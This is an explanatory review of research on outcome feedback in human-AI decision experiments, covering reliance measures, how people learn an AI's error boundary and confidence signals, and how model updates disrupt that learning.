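# Outcome feedback in human-AI experiments and its absence in real work

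## What outcome feedback is and how reliance on AI is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. For example, a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default, or a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, before deciding. Organisations like this arrangement because they expect the person to catch the system's mistakes. How well people do this depends partly on what they know about those mistakes, and they can learn little about them unless they eventually find out which decisions were right.

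Outcome feedback means showing the decision-maker the correct answer after a decision. Some experiments on human-AI decisions provide it every time, but most never do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, found it in only 10 of 74 studies. At work, the answer often comes late, only for some decisions, or never. Experiments with feedback may therefore overstate what people and AI achieve together in jobs where nobody learns the outcome, while those without it may understate what people could achieve if they had a chance to learn.

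### A typical experiment

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, followed the usual pattern. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform and had them make predictions about real individuals from old data sets. Depending on the group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. Each trial, meaning one decision in the series, ran as follows:

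1. The participant read a short profile of the person.
2. The participant gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it.
3. The AI's answer appeared, with a brief explanation.
4. The participant gave a final answer, which could be the same or different, and rated their confidence again.

A fifth step is optional. In it the participant learns the ground truth, which is the answer or outcome that the researchers use to score the decision as right or wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba's procedure includes that step after three practice trials but not in the 50 trials that counted. Before seeing any advice, people were right about 64% of the time. The AI advisers were simple statistical models that the researchers had picked because each got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, or 70%. (Some participants saw a panel of three or five such advisers; the figures below are for those who saw one.)

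Most researchers now ask participants for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found this design in 20. Four studies, some of which used both designs, showed the advice together with the case. Without a first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether someone followed the AI or reached the same answer independently.

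### Forms of feedback

Feedback after every trial is the most informative kind, and a few jobs come close to it. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow, for example, will know by tomorrow evening whether it rained. Aggregate feedback is much less informative because it gives the AI's overall accuracy on a set of cases but doesn't identify which ones the AI got wrong, as when a supplier tells a bank what share of last year's fraud alerts proved correct.

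Feedback can also be complete but delayed. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and by then will have approved many more loans. Partial feedback covers only some decisions. For example, a personnel manager sees how the people they hired performed, but not how the rejected candidates would have done. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for cases like this, where the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Some people get no feedback at all, such as a helpline worker who refers callers elsewhere and never hears from them again.

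### How often the AI errs, and when

A made-up example with 100 cases, 80 of type A and 20 of type B, shows why these differences matter. The AI is right on every type A case and wrong on every type B case. The human is right on 70% of each type.

| Strategy | Type A (80 cases) | Type B (20 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ignores the AI | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Human always follows the AI | 80 | 0 | 80 |
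| Human follows the AI on A and own judgment on B | 80 | 14 | 94 |

The last row shows complementarity, which Berger and colleagues call synergy: the human and AI together score higher than either does alone. The 14-point gain over the AI's own score depends entirely on knowing the error boundary, which divides the kinds of case the AI gets right from the kinds it gets wrong.

Knowing only that the AI is right 80% of the time is much less useful. The best a person can do with that figure alone is always follow the AI and score 80. Many people would instead follow it most of the time, which would count as calibrated reliance, meaning that the degree to which they follow the AI matches its overall accuracy. Someone who follows it on 80 cases picked without regard to type has an expected score of 78, slightly worse than if they always followed it. The expected score is 94 if those 80 are exactly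 the type-A cases, and 74 if they are all the B cases and 60 of the A cases. The rate of following is the same each time, but the scores differ by up to 20 points.

Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard than calibrated reliance. It means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An aggregate accuracy figure can support calibrated reliance, but appropriate reliance requires people to learn when the AI errs, and feedback on individual cases is the most direct way to learn that.

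(The 94 assumes that the human chooses between their own answer and the AI's. On yes/no questions, someone who knew that the AI always failed on type B could reverse its answer and score 100. Real error boundaries are seldom so clean.)

People who never see outcomes can still see whether the AI agrees with them, and judging its accuracy that way is called the agreement heuristic. With yes/no questions, the human and the AI in the example agree on 62 of the 100 cases, which are the 56 type-A cases where both are right and the 6 type-B cases where both are wrong. An AI that is 80% accurate therefore looks 62% accurate to someone using the heuristic. Agreement still carries some information, because the two agree on 70% of the type-A cases and only 30% of the type-B cases. A person who compared the types might suspect a boundary between them, but would have to guess whether the errors were their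 own or the AI's.

### Scoring reliance

The simplest measures of reliance do not use the ground truth. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates, the usual measure is weight of advice, which is how far the person moves toward the AI's estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and their first one. Someone who first says 100, sees the AI's 200 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 0.3. A high value on any of these measures may be good or bad.

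Researchers use the ground truth to score *appropriate* reliance, but Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on how to do so. Ten of the studies they reviewed count any acceptance of right advice as appropriate, even if the person already had that answer. Another ten compute two rates, using only trials where the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer against wrong advice.

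In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, those rates were 59% and 49%. In the reoffending task, where the AI was equally accurate, they were 36% and 73%, so people deferred more about incomes. Adding the two rates helps show whether people could tell good advice from bad. If someone settles disagreements at random, following the AI with some fixed probability, the rates add up to 100% on average. The sums were 108% for income, 109% for reoffending and 98% for dating (42% and 56%). These are averages over people who differed a lot, but they suggest that people barely distinguished good advice from bad.

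Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, scored reliance in a different way. They showed 240 people 16 used-car listings each and asked whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had supplied the ground truth. The AI's verdict appeared along with the listing, and the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was right on exactly 75% of them. One group saw only that verdict. Another saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data as well, each with an explanation. Every trial falls into one of four categories:

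| Category | Advice | Participant | Verdict only | Fullest display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence | Right | Followed | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Detrimental override | Right | Overrode | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Detrimental adherence | Wrong | Followed | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Corrective override | Wrong | Overrode | 10.9% | 8.9% |

The appropriate reliance score, which combines correct adherence and corrective override, rose from 61.8% with the verdict only to 66.9% with the fullest display. Participants who saw the fullest display followed right advice more often (77% of the time versus 68%) but caught fewer errors (35% versus 44%). The sum of the two rates barely changed, from 112% to 113%, so participants were more compliant but hardly more discerning. The score still rose because the AI was usually right, so following it more often led to more correct decisions. Accepting every verdict would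 have scored 75%, so neither group reached complementarity. Across all the groups, participants overrode right advice more than twice as often as they corrected wrong advice.

The procedure Mishra and colleagues describe has no step where participants learn the experts' verdict, so they had little chance to find out that their overrides were hurting them. Participants also don't give an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the measured "adherence" must include some people who would have given the same answer anyway.

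### Wrong beliefs and wrong choices

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) try to separate two reasons a person can fail to use an AI well. The first is a wrong belief about how likely the AI is to be right, either in general or on the case at hand. The second is a bad choice given one's beliefs. For example, someone may know that the AI is more accurate than they are on a certain type of case and still overrule it, perhaps because they misjudge what is at stake. Or they may care about something that the researcher's scoring leaves out, in which case the choice may not be bad.

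Outcome feedback should mainly affect people's beliefs, because it gives them evidence about when the AI is right and when they are. It may also show them that their way of choosing loses them points, but it will not change the mind of someone who values making their own decisions.

Guo and colleagues do not measure beliefs directly. They compare what people scored with what an ideally rational decision-maker would have scored, given the same information and a choice between the human's first answer and the AI's. Their *rational baseline* is the better of the human alone and the AI alone, 80 in the example above. Their *rational benchmark* is the best score from choosing case by case, 94 if the types are recognisable. The difference, 14, is the most that combining the two can add. They then divide the shortfall from the benchmark into two parts:

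- Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. It is the benchmark minus the best score possible at the person's actual rate of following, divided by the difference of 14.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. It is that best possible score minus the person's actual score, again divided by 14.

The rate of following counts only cases where the human and the AI disagree. The yes/no version of the example has 38 such cases. The AI is right on 24 (all type A) and the human on 14 (all type B), so the ideal rate is 24 out of 38, or 63%. A person who always follows the AI scores 80, the best possible score at a rate of 100%, so their entire shortfall is reliance loss. A person who follows it on 24 of the 38 cases at random has the ideal rate and an expected score of about 76, and their entire shortfall is discrimination loss. Neither person knows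 the error boundary, so the measured split, though useful, does not correspond neatly to the distinction between beliefs and choices.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as themselves. Nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss rather than reliance loss. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but correcting only how often they followed it would have improved their performance only slightly.

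Another re-analysis covers a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, so no amount of feedback could have produced much complementarity. Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had less discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explaining its answer, which is a little surprising because an overall figure does not distinguish one case from another. Guo and colleagues expect that whatever reduces one loss will probably affect the other.

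### When experience teaches

Whether feedback leads to learning depends on the setting. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked learning environments in 2001, and *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) restated the distinction. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects each outcome to the judgment it bears on. In a wicked one, it is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth's standard example is a New York physician of the early 20th century who was famous for detecting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients. His feedback was plentiful but misleading, because it all seemed to confirm a skill he did not have.

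Kahneman and Klein (2009) come from rival schools, one known for studying the errors of intuition and the other for studying the successes of experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed on two conditions for learning from experience. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events. Second, people need an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fire commanders and nurses in neonatal units largely meet both conditions. Long-term political forecasters don't meet the first, so feedback would not be enough for them to learn. Many professionals meet the conditions for only some of their tasks. Financial and intelligence analysts, for example, may get good feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on long-term ones is "delayed,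 sparse, and ambiguous", and Kahneman and Klein expect this to lead to overconfidence.

Both conditions apply to learning about an AI. In the 100-case example, validity means that a person can tell a type-B case by looking at it. If the types look identical, a person who gets feedback after every trial can learn only the 80% figure, and the best available score stays at 80. If the types look different but the person never sees outcomes, disagreement is their only hint about what the difference means.

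Hogarth and colleagues add that the setting in which people learn should match the one in which they use what they learned. In their example, a personnel manager trusts a test that predicted performance well in the past. The test may mislead if the manager only saw results for people who passed it, if the local university has since lowered its admission standards, or if the people hired did well because they had excellent mentors. A person who has learned an AI's error boundary from perfect feedback runs a similar risk when the supplier updates the system or when the cases at work differ from those in the experiment.

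## An assembly-line game in which players learn when the AI errs

The idea of an error boundary comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*. To study how people learn one, they used a computer game in which no other skill earns money. Players stand at a virtual assembly line and decide whether each passing object is defective. The objects differ in features such as size, colour and shape. An AI named Marvin gives a verdict on each object, and the player either accepts it or presses a "compute" button, which always produces the right answer. The payment for the round follows immediately:

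| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that Marvin is right about an object, accepting earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents. Computing earns nothing, so accepting earns more only when *p* is above 0.8.

Bansal and colleagues chose these payoffs to imitate high-stakes decisions, where a mistake does far more harm than a success does good. The payoffs also make overall accuracy a poor guide to when to accept the AI's verdict. Suppose Marvin had the record of the AI in the earlier 100-case example, right on all 80 type-A cases and wrong on all 20 type-B cases. Accepting every verdict would earn 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents, the same as computing every time. Accepting at random would also earn nothing on average. A player who accepted on type A and computed on type B would earn $3.20,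 so players can expect to profit only if they know which cases Marvin gets wrong.

### How players learned

The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. To remove people who were not playing seriously, they discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, which left about 19 per version. But someone who tried hard and never worked out when Marvin erred would also have scored badly, so the results describe the more successful players and probably make learning look easier than it was.

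The experiment measures learning by regret, the gap between what a player earned in a round and what someone who knew the boundary would have earned. Regret is 16 cents for accepting a wrong verdict and 4 cents for computing when Marvin was right. Average regret started high, especially in rounds where Marvin was wrong, and fell as the game went on. Bansal's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, which includes the same experiment, adds that regret converged to zero for most players.

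One player's record shows that learning can be roundabout even when the AI's errors follow a two-part rule, the objects have only three visible features, and every decision gets perfect feedback. Marvin failed only on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the player learned to compute on small red circles and then on all red circles. Small blue circles came as a surprise and caused several more losses before the player began to compute on those too. After one last mistake, on a small red circle, the player treated all small circles alike and made no further errors. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45 of 100.

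Bansal and colleagues distinguish two ways a player can get the boundary partly right. A player who suspects only small red circles has over-fitted and will miss some of Marvin's errors. A player who suspects all small shapes has over-generalised and will include cases that Marvin gets right. The payments correct the first mistake much more strongly than the second. The player who over-fits eventually loses 16 cents, while the player who computes on every small shape gets zero each time, whether Marvin was right or wrong. To discover that Marvin can handle small squares, that second player would have to notice that the computed answers kept matching Marvin's.

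### What makes an error boundary learnable

Bansal and colleagues varied two properties of the error boundary, parsimony and stochasticity, and one property of the task, its dimensionality.

A boundary is parsimonious if it has a short description. "Red and square" is more parsimonious than "red and square, or small and circle". Players earned more over the last 50 rounds when the boundary was a single combination of features than when it was two. Some features may be easier to notice than others, so the researchers gave different players equivalent boundaries with different features, such as "blue and circle" in place of "red and square".

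Longer descriptions did not always lower scores, however. When the boundary was a single combination of conditions and the number of visible features was held fixed, scores rose as the researchers added conditions. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. For example, "small, red, striped circles" covers fewer objects than "small circles".

Dimensionality, the number of features the player can see, ranged from two to seven, and scores generally fell as it grew. One reason is that there are more rules to consider. If each feature has two possible values, there are 4 two-part rules with two features, 12 with three and 84 with seven. Real cases have many more than seven features, although an experienced professional may know which to ignore.

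Stochasticity is the degree to which the boundary is blurred. With a clean boundary, Marvin is wrong on every object that fits the rule and right on every other object. The researchers compared this with three blurred versions. The last two columns below apply the break-even formula to each:

| Marvin's error rate, objects that fit the rule | Marvin's error rate, other objects | Average earnings from accepting, fits the rule | Average earnings from accepting, other |
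|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In every row, the best policy is to compute on objects that fit the rule and accept the rest. In the first three versions, the share of players who chose the best action rose over time, and the trend line reached 100%. In the fourth, where Marvin could err on either side of the boundary, the share stayed close to 50%.

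Part of the reason is that, outside the rule, Marvin is right 85% of the time in that version, barely above the break-even point of 80%. Telling those two rates apart with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 200 observations, but the game had only 100 rounds. Players also had little reason to persist, since perfect knowledge of the boundary would have earned them only a cent per accepted object. So even complete and exact feedback on every trial can teach people very little if the errors are irregular enough.

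Blurring only one side also had an effect. In the 70% version, fewer than half of the players accepted Marvin's verdict in some rounds where it was right, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that irregular errors make it hard to trust Marvin. Some of this distrust may have been sensible, because Marvin is right only 30% of the time when an object fits the rule. A player who knows that should compute, even though Marvin will sometimes be right.

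In real work, the boundary between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong is likely to be blurred. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons. A model may use a simpler rule that gets a few cases near its dividing lines wrong. The outcome may be partly unpredictable. Or the person and the AI may see different information, so that two cases look identical to the person but different to the AI. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider these problems when choosing between models, and even accept slightly lower accuracy for a boundary that users can learn.

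### What the game leaves out

The players have no skill at the task because the game randomly generates the rule for what counts as defective. The compute button stands in for human expertise. This deliberate simplification removes much of what makes reliance difficult. Pressing compute always gives the right answer, but a doctor who overrules an AI may be wrong, and so has to learn two error boundaries, the AI's and their own. The doctor can also be misled by the agreement heuristic, which doesn't affect the players because they have no answers of their own to compare with Marvin's.

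The reward is also instant and exact. Bansal and colleagues define AI-advised decision-making as a repeating cycle in which a case arrives, the AI suggests an action, the human decides, and the environment returns a reward. Their examples include a doctor who uses a prediction of whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and a judge who uses a prediction of reoffending, but in both jobs the next case arrives before the outcome does. Nobody played the game without rewards, so the experiment provides no estimate of how much feedback contributes. It does show that people can learn an error boundary from feedback when the boundary is clean and the rule is short.

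Another doubt is how far findings from work with AIs like Marvin, which gives a yes-or-no verdict on simple shapes, extend to generative AI, where users write open-ended requests and may not know whether a failure was the tool's fault or their own. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) raise this doubt in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. In their experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants guessed before each attempt whether it would succeed, and then saw the result. Afterwards they bid real money for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent prize for a correct diagram.

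Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. They did not differ significantly by whether the failures fell on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents). This could mean that people notice how often an AI errs more than when it errs, but the averages may hide what players learned. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average about the same. Anthis and colleagues call for experiments that vary how easily people can learn the pattern of errors. Few exist so far, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also describes little prior research comparing one pattern with another.

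### Classifying noisy images

People are already skilled at recognising everyday objects. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to sort 256 photographs into 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The photographs ranged from perfectly clear to so distorted that they were almost unrecognisable. Each participant worked with one of three AI classifiers, which were on average less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. On 192 trials the AI's suggestion appeared beside the image, in darker green when the AI was more confident. Participants worked alone on the other 64. They rated their own confidence on every trial, and then the screen showed the correct category, with any AI suggestion still visible beside it.

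Participants did better with AI help than without it, whichever classifier they had. They also came close to an upper bound that the researchers calculated afterwards, which counted an image as correct if either the human or the AI would have got it right. No real person could follow that rule, because it requires knowing who is right in every disagreement. These participants used their AI much better than those in the used-car experiment of Mishra and colleagues, who would have scored higher by accepting every AI verdict.

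*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on the same task, reports that people with help from the weakest, middle and strongest classifiers were right 57%, 62% and 68% of the time. In a second experiment, in which 75 people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, the figures were 56%, 61% and 65%. With the weakest classifier, people and AI together did better than either alone. With the other two, they did about as well as the AI alone, which falls short of complementarity. If those pairs were also near the upper bound, the bound can't have been far above the AI's own score, and even a perfect judge of the AI could have gained little.

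Tejeda and colleagues also estimated each group's policy, meaning how likely people were to take the AI's suggestion at each combination of their own confidence and the AI's. They compared these policies with randomly generated ones. The average policies ranked at the 97th, 87th and 92nd percentile for the three classifiers. These ranks are high, but many of the random policies were foolish, such as following the AI mainly when it was unsure and the person was confident. Participants followed the more accurate classifiers more often. Nobody had told them how accurate their classifier was, so they must have learned this during the experiment.

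Tejeda Lemus and colleagues credit feedback as one of three causes of the success. The other two are that people are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure, and that having to rate their confidence made them think harder. Every participant had all three advantages, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The AI's displayed confidence must have helped too. Marvin's players had to discover which objects were risky, whereas here a pale shade of green marked many of the AI's likely errors, and people needed only to learn how far to trust the shade. The policies are also averages over the whole session, so they do not show how people arrived at them. *Learning to Trust* (2026) addresses that question by modelling learning over successive trials. Both image papers acknowledge that feedback is not always available in real settings and call for research on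 the effects of delayed feedback.

### When the AI changes

Players need time to learn an AI's error boundary, and an update to the AI can undo that learning. Bansal and colleagues tested this with the same game in another 2019 study, which the thesis also includes. After players had had time to learn when Marvin erred, the researchers replaced it with a more accurate version. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a general-audience account of the research, shows that earnings dropped after an update at round 75 that conflicted with what players had learned.

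Extending the 100-case example shows how a more accurate AI can reduce a player's earnings. Marvin is wrong on the 20 small circles, and a player who knows this earns $3.20 by accepting the other 80 verdicts. An update then fixes all the small circles but introduces errors on 10 large squares, so Marvin's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The player, still following the old rule, accepts 70 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones and earns 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents, a drop of more than 60%. If the update had fixed 10 of the small circles and changed nothing else, accuracy would also be 90%, but the player would still earn $3.20 by following the old rule.

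Bansal and colleagues call the second kind of update backward compatible. They measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. This is 70 out of 80 for the first update and 80 out of 80 for the second. In the experiment, compatible updates raised team performance and incompatible ones lowered it, even though both made the AI more accurate. They also report that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes prediction tasks. Penalising new errors during training made updates more compatible but reduced accuracy somewhat. *MUSCLE* (2024) found the same problem in large language models across a variety of tasks, with updates making them worse at some things they had previously done correctly.

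Team performance eventually recovers as users learn the new boundary, according to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), but the period before that could be dangerous in medicine. Recovery depends on feedback. In the game, a player would notice the change after a few 16-cent losses on large squares. Someone who never sees outcomes could keep applying the old rule indefinitely, and would probably feel safer doing so after hearing that the new version is more accurate.

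A simulation with hospital records suggests how large such a shift can be. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied a model that ranks emergency patients by their risk of needing admission, so that staff can review the top 20% first. They compared two updates, one that retrained the model on the same kinds of data and one that added laboratory results, which only some patients have three hours after arrival. The second update caught more of the patients who were later admitted, but among those without laboratory results it caught only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% after plain retraining. Records from a second hospital showed almost the same pattern. No clinicians took part, but any who had come to rely on the list for untested patients would have seen those patients drop off it for no visible reason. Setting separate alert thresholds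 for patients with and without laboratory results undid most or all of the loss.

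## A dot-comparison task in which people learn to reinterpret AI confidence

People in the noisy-image task had to learn how far to trust a shade of green. Li and Steyvers isolate that kind of learning in *Learning to Trust*. They paid 200 people on the recruitment site Prolific to watch one-second animations of moving coloured dots. After each animation, an AI stated which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right, immediately found out, and earned a cent for each correct judgment. The 50 trials took about nine minutes.

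The task was presented as a comparison of dots, but the colours always had equal numbers of them, so looking harder did not help. The researchers counted the AI's answer as right on half the trials. They drew its confidence from one range of values when it was right and another when it was wrong. To do better than chance, participants had to work out what the AI's confidence meant without being told.

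Each participant saw one of four signals. The second and third columns give the middle of each confidence range, and the last two show how often people judged the AI correctly:

| Signal | AI's confidence when right | AI's confidence when wrong | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
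| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to read the overconfident and underconfident signals as well as the standard one. At first they accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious of it.

The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Participants started below chance because they assumed, reasonably, that a confident AI was more likely to be right. The final average of 69% combines people who worked out the reversal with people who did not. The researchers counted anyone who scored 60% or less over the last 20 trials as a non-learner, which included 44% of this group and under 15% of each of the others. The cut-off is rough, since someone guessing at random has about a 13% chance of scoring above 60% on 20 trials. Still, a large minority failed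 to learn a simple rule after seeing 50 immediate, accurate outcomes.

### A model of the learning

The researchers' model assumes that each participant mentally converts the AI's stated confidence into an expected accuracy. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 10% has about −2.2. If *c* is the AI's confidence and *v* is the accuracy the participant expects, then:

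log-odds(*v*) = *b* + *w* × log-odds(*c*)

The intercept *b* is baseline trust, meaning how much a person trusts the AI when it reports 50% confidence. The slope *w* is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the confidence at face value. Someone with *w* = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative *w* trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher.

Both numbers change after each outcome, following a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to describe conditioning. Its main idea is that people learn in proportion to their surprise. Let *g* be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is δ = *g* − *v*, and the updates are:

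new *b* = *b* + α × δ

new *w* = *w* + α × δ × log-odds(*c*)

The learning rate, α, sets how strongly people react to feedback. Each participant has four learning rates in the model, because *b* and *w* may change at different speeds and may respond differently to right and wrong answers.

The fitted starting values averaged *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Suppose a participant with those values sees the AI report 90% confidence and then learns that it was wrong. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 throughout, the update runs as follows:

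1. The expected log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, so the participant expects the AI to be right about 89% of the time.
2. The AI was wrong, so δ = 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.44.
4. Sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.34.
5. The next time the AI reports 90%, the expected log-odds are 0.44 + 0.34 × 2.20 = 1.18, or an accuracy of about 76%.

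That one error also changes what the participant expects at other levels of confidence. At 50% confidence, expected accuracy falls from 65% to 61%, but at 10% it rises from 29% to 43% because the slope is now flatter. Enough high-confidence errors and low-confidence correct answers would turn the slope negative, which is how the model can learn the reversed signal.

Correct answers have much less effect than errors. If the AI had been right, expected accuracy at 90% confidence would have risen only from 89% to 90%. After the error, the AI would need about five correct answers in a row at that confidence to bring expected accuracy back to 89%.

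If nobody reveals the outcome, *g* has no value, so the prediction error cannot be computed and the rule makes no update. The participant would still expect 89% accuracy after 5,000 trials, whatever the AI's real accuracy. In other settings, people without outcomes can fall back on the agreement heuristic, but the dot task and the assembly-line game rule that out. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that agreement is critical to trust in an adviser, with or without feedback.

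### How well the model fits

The fitted model matched 75% of participants' judgments. In the three conditions that most people mastered, *w* rose from about 0.5 to 2.7–2.9, so people came to treat confidence as a much stronger cue. *b* fell to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and rose to 2.5 for the underconfident one.

These values imply a cut-off, the confidence level above which a participant judges the AI to be right. For the average participant, it started at about 30%. With the overconfident AI it rose to about 66%, most of the way to the best possible cut-off of 75%. With the underconfident AI it ended at about 29%, but it had barely needed to move, since the best possible cut-off was 25%.

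People still underestimated how informative the signal was. The researchers' settings imply an ideal slope of 8, far steeper than any slope participants learned. Even the standard AI was not calibrated in the ordinary sense. It was right about 96% of the time when it reported 60% confidence, and about 4% of the time when it reported 40%. Participants could do well without knowing this because they only had to say "correct" or "wrong", but someone deciding whether to pay for a second opinion would need the actual probability.

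For the reversed signal, the difference between learners and non-learners in the model is how fast they changed *w*. After the AI was wrong, learners had a rate of 0.50 and non-learners 0.015. Learners ended with a slope of −2.15. Non-learners ended at almost exactly zero, which means they stopped believing that high confidence was a good sign but didn't conclude that it was a bad one. These rates describe the failure more than they explain it, because the researchers estimated them from the same judgments that showed who had learned. However, the non-learners' baseline trust changed about as fast as the learners' did, which suggests that they were not generally unresponsive.

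The rule also assumes that every outcome changes people's beliefs at least slightly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which 240 participants completed 30 trials on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, they saw whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67% of cases.

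Some of this is compatible with the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A person whose expectation rises from 89% to 90% may well leave the slider where it is, and Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged rating may hide a small change in belief. They also found that ratings were more likely to change after surprising outcomes, as the rule predicts. But some participants never changed their rating during the 30 trials, so a smooth average learning curve can include people who apparently learned nothing.

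### What made learning easy

An ideal observer of the dot task could tell whether the AI was right 97% of the time. The AI was wrong on about 25 of the 50 trials, so participants saw many errors and many successes. Confidence was the only useful cue, so they did not have to search for it among other features, as players of the assembly-line game did. The cue was also very reliable. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the AI was more confident in the right one over 99% of the time (or less confident in it, when the signal was reversed).

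Real AI confidence can be far less informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematics problems in geometric analysis for which it estimated its chance of success at 50% or more. Its stated chance averaged 62% on the 87 problems that passed checks, but it solved only 9 of them (10%). A solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one 71% of the time.

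This looks like the overconfident signal in the dot task, but it is much less useful. Problems that the model rated at 75% or above had a success rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the rest. A user could use that difference to choose which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the AI would be right, as in the dot task, because failure was more likely than success at every level of confidence. Someone who always predicted failure would have been right 90% of the time. Open conjectures are an extreme test, and confidence may be more informative in routine work.

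One AI can also need different corrections on different kinds of question. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. A user who applied a single *b* and *w* to all its answers would be wrong about at least one of these kinds of question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so the habits a person learned with one of these models would be wrong for the other.

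### Ten trials of feedback

An experiment with less favourable conditions had much weaker results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people identify which of three American cities a photograph showed. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. Participants practised on 10 photographs and then did 30 more without feedback, to imitate work where the true answer is not immediately available.

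In the first experiment, the 126 participants got no feedback on the practice photographs either. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as such. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. In a second experiment, another 126 people learned the correct answer after each practice photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. This time, 76% of those with the underconfident AI and 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as such.

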